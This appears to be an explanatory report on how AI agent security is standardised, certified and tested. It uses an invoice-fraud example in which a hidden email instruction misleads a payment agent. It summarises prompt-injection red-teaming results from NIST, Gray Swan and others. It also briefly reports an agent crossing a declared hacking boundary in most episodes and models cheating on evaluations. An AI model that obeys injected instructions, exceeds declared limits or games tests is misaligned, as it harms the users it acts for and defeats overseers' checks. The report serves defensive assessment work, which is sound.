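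Unlike the management standards, the draft has sections on adversarial testing, the events that trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. It covers management systems in an annex of recommendations. It states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. Providers may often rely on this exception for prompt injection, because nobody has a dependable way to prevent it.

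The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity for the infrastructure around an AI system. This exclusion is sensible for most AI systems but hard to apply to agents. In the invoice example, the most reliable defence is an ordinary program that compares the account with the supplier record. An assessor might treat that program as a measure to limit the impact of an attack, which the draft covers, or as conventional security, which it leaves to other standards.

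### Presumption of conformity and the new deadlines

The standard will gain legal force under the Act only if the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal after publication. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the published text accurately reflects the law. Citation creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that the standard covers, and authorities can still challenge that presumption with evidence that a system falls short.

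Only one AI Act standard, the management standard EN 18286, had reached that stage by late October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider that follows it gets no presumption that its system resists attack, which Article 15 covers.

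The standards are late. The Commission requested them in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

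Under the original date of 2 August 2026, many providers would have had to comply with Article 15 more than five months before the forecast publication of the cybersecurity standard. The new dates allow the standard to be finished first, but leave little room for further delay. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to citation. If prEN 18282 is published on 12 January 2027 and citation takes as long, the Commission would cite it in mid-April, about seven and a half months before the first deadline.

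CEN and CENELEC have also adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on delayed AI standards. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, and comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. If the committee does this with prEN 18282, a request to cover tool calls or delegation would not affect the first edition.

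These deadlines probably won't apply to the payment agent, because paying invoices is not among the listed high-risk areas. They would probably apply to a group of agents that screens job applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A provider therefore can't avoid the duties by splitting the screening among several agents or by having a person approve the result.

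In most of the listed areas, the Act lets providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside tester. A customer who wants independent evidence about an agent's behaviour has to get it from another source.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, and notes that AIUC has mapped them to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agent list.

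The scheme's tests resemble the invoice fraud much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. Schellman, the scheme's first auditor, lists prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls among the risks. In a press release about its own certificate, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, said that certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. This is a vendor's account, and the number of scenarios means little unless we also know how many the agent failed.

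The table shows how the work is divided.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | AIUC |
| Helping the vendor fix gaps before the test | AIUC |
| Testing the agent, at least quarterly | AIUC |
| Auditing the evidence, once a year | An auditor that the vendor chooses |
| Approving the auditors | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Insuring certified agents | AIUC |

Vendors pay for certification. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He also cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. This incentive applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps instead of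 passing to other insurers.

The auditors provide a partial check. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the vendors it audits. But it audits evidence, while AIUC runs the tests after helping the vendor prepare for them. ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredits Schellman's ISO/IEC 42001 work, but Schellman's authority for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC. BSI, another established certification body, also offers the scheme, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the same combination of hostile testing and audit.

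AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The payment firm might certify its payment agent after tests in which the agent ignores every hidden instruction. In the invoice fraud, however, the payment agent receives only an ordinary instruction with the wrong account number. The certificate covers only one of the two companies' agents involved in the failure.

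Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He adds that a vendor can satisfy the requirements for some judgment-based controls with documents alone.

### Changes after the assessment

The payment firm could replace its agent's model the day after a test. If it changes the model, instructions or tools every two weeks, it releases about six versions between quarterly tests, and each test covers only one of them. If customers can also switch ten tools on or off independently, the agent has 1,024 possible configurations (2¹⁰), and an assessor will test only a few. Parties other than the payment firm may also change the remote tools the agent uses.

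Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, takes an older approach and certifies one exact version. This works for a smart card whose software rarely changes, but the certificate for an agent updated every two weeks would almost always be out of date.

The AI Act is more flexible. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For example, a provider could plan to adopt new model versions that pass a fixed set of tests and to add tools that only read data. It would then need a new assessment if it added a tool that changes records and this affected compliance. But a provider can describe its planned changes so broadly that almost nothing counts as unplanned.

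ETSI requires new threat modelling when a new setting or configuration option raises security risks, but it only recommends new security tests after "major" updates, and it doesn't define "major". Changing one sentence in a tool's description seems minor compared with replacing the model, but that sentence could contain a prompt injection.

For the payment agent, certifying the gateway that enforces the payment rule would be more useful. An assessor could replace the agent with a program that requests forbidden payments, check that the gateway refuses them, and confirm that the agent has no other route to the bank. The result would hold whichever model the payment firm used, until somebody changed the gateway, its rule or the records it relies on. An agent that answers customers' complaints has no such rule for a gateway to enforce, so the assessor has to test the agent's behaviour again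 after each significant change.

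## Testing whether the controls hold

An assessor can check the payment gateway by attempting a few forbidden payments, because the gateway applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer every time. The agent behind the gateway needs far more tests, since it may ignore a hidden instruction in one run and follow the same instruction in the next.

### Examine, interview, test

SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, is the companion guide to the SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST completed the current revision in January 2022. According to NIST, the guide gives assessors procedures to verify that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired results. The table applies the guide's three assessment methods to the least-privilege control on the payment agent.

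| Method | What it involves | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reviewing documents, settings or activities | Read the gateway's rule and the agent's list of permissions |
| Interview | Talking to the people responsible | Ask the administrator who may change the rule, and what happens when a supplier changes banks |
| Test | Running a mechanism under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one | Request 840 euros for an account that is not on file, and check that the gateway refuses |

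The depth and coverage of an assessment determine how much work the assessor does. In a related guide for contractors' systems, NIST lets the customer set both. An assessor can also check whether several controls work together, as The Art of Service's *Assess Security and Privacy Capabilities* explains. For the invoice, the gateway and the supplier record could each pass a separate test even though a clerk defeats both by copying account numbers from emails into the record.

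These methods suit conventional software, where one well-chosen test shows how the program handles that case until someone changes it. But if the mail agent follows the fraudster's hidden line in 30% of runs, a single test has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and five tests would all miss it about 17% of the time. An assessor who records the control as satisfied after one test therefore has little evidence that it works.

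### How many clean tests are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this limit, fewer than one in 20 such test series would have no failures.

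| Clean runs, with no failures | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A company that wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 4,700 runs in total. At one minute per run, 3,000 runs take 50 hours, and the company has to repeat them whenever it changes the model.

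The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, then by the same arithmetic up to 2.3% of attacks could still succeed.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A fraudster whose attack works 0.1% of the time has about the same chance after sending 1,000 emails, which cost almost nothing. So 3,000 clean runs do not rule out an attack that would probably succeed eventually.

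### Attackers who adapt

All of these figures depend on the assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which doesn't fit real results well. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the assumption held, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios were easy to break while in others nearly every attack failed, so further attempts on the harder ones added few successes.

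An attacker who learns from his failures pushes the figure the other way. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose the fraudster starts with a 0.1% chance of success per email and doubles it after every ten emails by studying the replies. The probability that he succeeds at least once in 50 emails is about 27%, compared with about 5% if the chance stayed at 0.1%.

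The more basic problem is that 3/n only applies to attacks like those in the sample. A tester who sends the same hidden line 3,000 times learns how often that line works, but the fraudster can write a different one. Willison (2026) made this point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts. The formula would put its failure rate below 0.05%, but he warned that the attempts give no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. He still advised against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

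### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

The best-known demonstration of this problem is now mostly of historical interest. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's AI standards centre (CAISI), describes the centre's tests of agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent uses simulated tools for office work, travel booking, messaging and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a hostile instruction in something the agent reads.

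The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The centre then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They designed the attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for. These rates don't measure how vulnerable current models are. But both tests used the same model, so an assessor who had tried only the existing attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

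In a further test of five hostile tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. CAISI also cautioned against relying on such averages, because they give sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as stealing a user's files. A company testing the payment agent should report wrong payments separately from misfiled emails.

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human competitors attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task. According to a later study of a public competition, such adaptive attacks easily get past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

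### 271,588 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user.

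Participants succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2%. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable at 4.8%, followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Every model failed at least once. The two extremes show why a buyer needs more than one number:

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35% (13 of 37) |
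| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The attempt rate indicates how much work an attack takes, and the scenario rate indicates whether a persistent attacker is likely to get in at all. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% attempt rate is accurate, but the 35% scenario rate matters more to a company facing a persistent attacker.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Many failed when repeated on the same model, so a single test result may not recur, whether the attack succeeded or failed. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore give a misleadingly good result.

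The rates don't predict how often real agents will fail. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers rarely have. But each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. Dziemian's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's CAISI concludes that evaluations have to keep changing as attackers do.

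*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that was larger but whose results are more dated. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models, and more than 60,000 of those attacks led to policy violations.

### Newer models

Models have improved since then. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results on a Gray Swan benchmark from July 2026. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against the previous version, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own documentation for Opus 5, where Anthropic says the model's agentic safety improved most in resistance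 to prompt injection.

An agent's environment can affect its security as much as its model does. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company therefore can't assume that a good security result in a coding environment applies to an agent that reads invoices on a screen.

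The most recent results, from November, are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company tested Beam, its first open-weight model, and ten other models by placing one fixed hostile message in the content each agent read. Beam followed the message in 3.1% of episodes on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. Gray Swan also attacked Beam with an automated system that allowed up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts succeeded in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, including those for prompt injection. The two tests used different software around the model, so persistence alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

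### Defences inside and outside the model

A developer can train a model to resist injections or add a warning to its instructions. Reflection AI tested the second method with a short policy that told each agent to treat tool output as data and take instructions only from the user. The table shows five of the 11 models. The last column gives the change in ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

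| Model | Successful attacks, first task set | Successful attacks, second task set | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | −1.0 and −5.0 |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% | −1.0 and +1.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 0.5% | −5.2 and +1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% | −1.1 and −3.3 |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% | 0.0 and 0.0 |

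Adding a paragraph of policy text produced a large security gain with little loss on ordinary tasks. The two sets had only 97 and 60 ordinary tasks, so the 5-point loss on the second set amounts to three tasks and could be chance. The security gain is less certain than it looks, because every episode used the same hostile message, which did not change when the policy was added. Reflection AI limits the result to that one attack and notes that 0% means no observed successes, not a zero failure rate.

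Tests also have to report usefulness alongside security, because an agent can score well on security by doing nothing. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the hostile message in only 4.6% of episodes on the second task set without the policy, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks.

Other controls are enforced outside the model. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block injections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The company's payment gateway is a simpler example, and its security doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled.

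The gateway also delays legitimate payments. Suppose the company pays 10,000 invoices a month and 50 of them come from suppliers that have really changed banks. The gateway holds all 50 until a clerk confirms the new account by phone, which at ten minutes each takes her more than eight hours a month. Without the gateway, those payments would go through at once, but if 100 fraudsters each sent 15 emails and succeeded at the benchmark rate for Opus 5, two of the fraudsters would also be paid. The benchmark rate may not hold for these emails, and fraudsters who found that the attack worked would send more emails and ask for more than 840 euros.

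For payments, the gateway is clearly the better investment. Where no fixed rule applies, as with summaries of complaints, the company has to rely on the model's own resistance and accept that measurements of it are uncertain.

### Tests that are still missing

None of these tests covers delegation. They give one agent its tools and permissions at the start, so they can't show whether a payment agent could obtain more authority than the employee has, or keep its authority after she loses hers. Much of this would be easy to test, because authorization servers follow fixed rules. An assessor could request a token for a 1,200-euro payment when the limit is 1,000, present a token to the wrong service, and try to exchange a token just after the company withdraws the employee's authority.

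Systems of several agents are harder to test. Researchers have run experiments on small ones, but the large competitions and the developers' own figures cover single agents. Neither measures how often one agent accepts a false account number from another, which is how the invoice fraud succeeds.

A full deployment includes approval screens, memory, logs and tired staff, and an attacker may spend weeks on it. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), who work for the security vendor Cisco, found that closed models ranked differently and showed a different pattern of failures in longer conversations than in single-message tests. A three-week public contest that Reflection AI is co-sponsoring comes closer to real conditions, because participants attack the agent software that companies use.

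There is even less testing of what agents do without an attacker. Gray Swan gave Beam a hacking exercise with a declared boundary. Beam stayed inside the boundary in all five episodes when it could solve the exercise there, but crossed it in four of five when the only solution lay outside. Five episodes without a crossing are compatible with a true failure rate of 45%, and the second result suggests that the first depended on the task being easy enough. CAISI has also documented models cheating on agentic evaluations, so an assessor has to check how an agent passed.

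There is also no agreed pass mark. VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection results that four developers published in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported attack success rates in four settings, some after 100 or 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Reflection AI colours rates below 1% green in its tables but calls the colours a visual aid. PYMNTS, by contrast, describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

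A company can work out a pass mark from the loss it will accept. If it expects 1,000 hostile emails a year and will tolerate one fraudulent payment in ten years, it needs a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. To show that by testing the agent alone, it would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, using attacks as good as the fraudsters' own. Most companies can't do this, which is another reason to put the limit in the gateway.

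### Whether compliance prevents incidents

Even a perfect assessment shows only that a company has the controls a framework lists. No published study appears to have shown whether companies that follow the framework have fewer agent incidents. In January 2026, NIST was still asking companies how they measure the security of their agents, MeriTalk reported.

It would be difficult to compare incident rates at companies with and without the controls. Suppose 10% of companies without the controls have a serious agent incident each year, and the controls halve that rate. Researchers would need about 435 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to adopt a framework. Better logging could make the controls look harmful, because a company that records every tool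 call will discover incidents that other companies miss.

Vendors have an incentive to present compliance as protection. An August 2026 post in Gray Swan's *Latest News* treats this sales pitch as a sign of "snake oil". Gray Swan sells security testing and would benefit if buyers asked for tests instead of certificates, but a buyer can reasonably ask for both. The buyer can also ask how many attempts the tests included, who designed the attacks and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.
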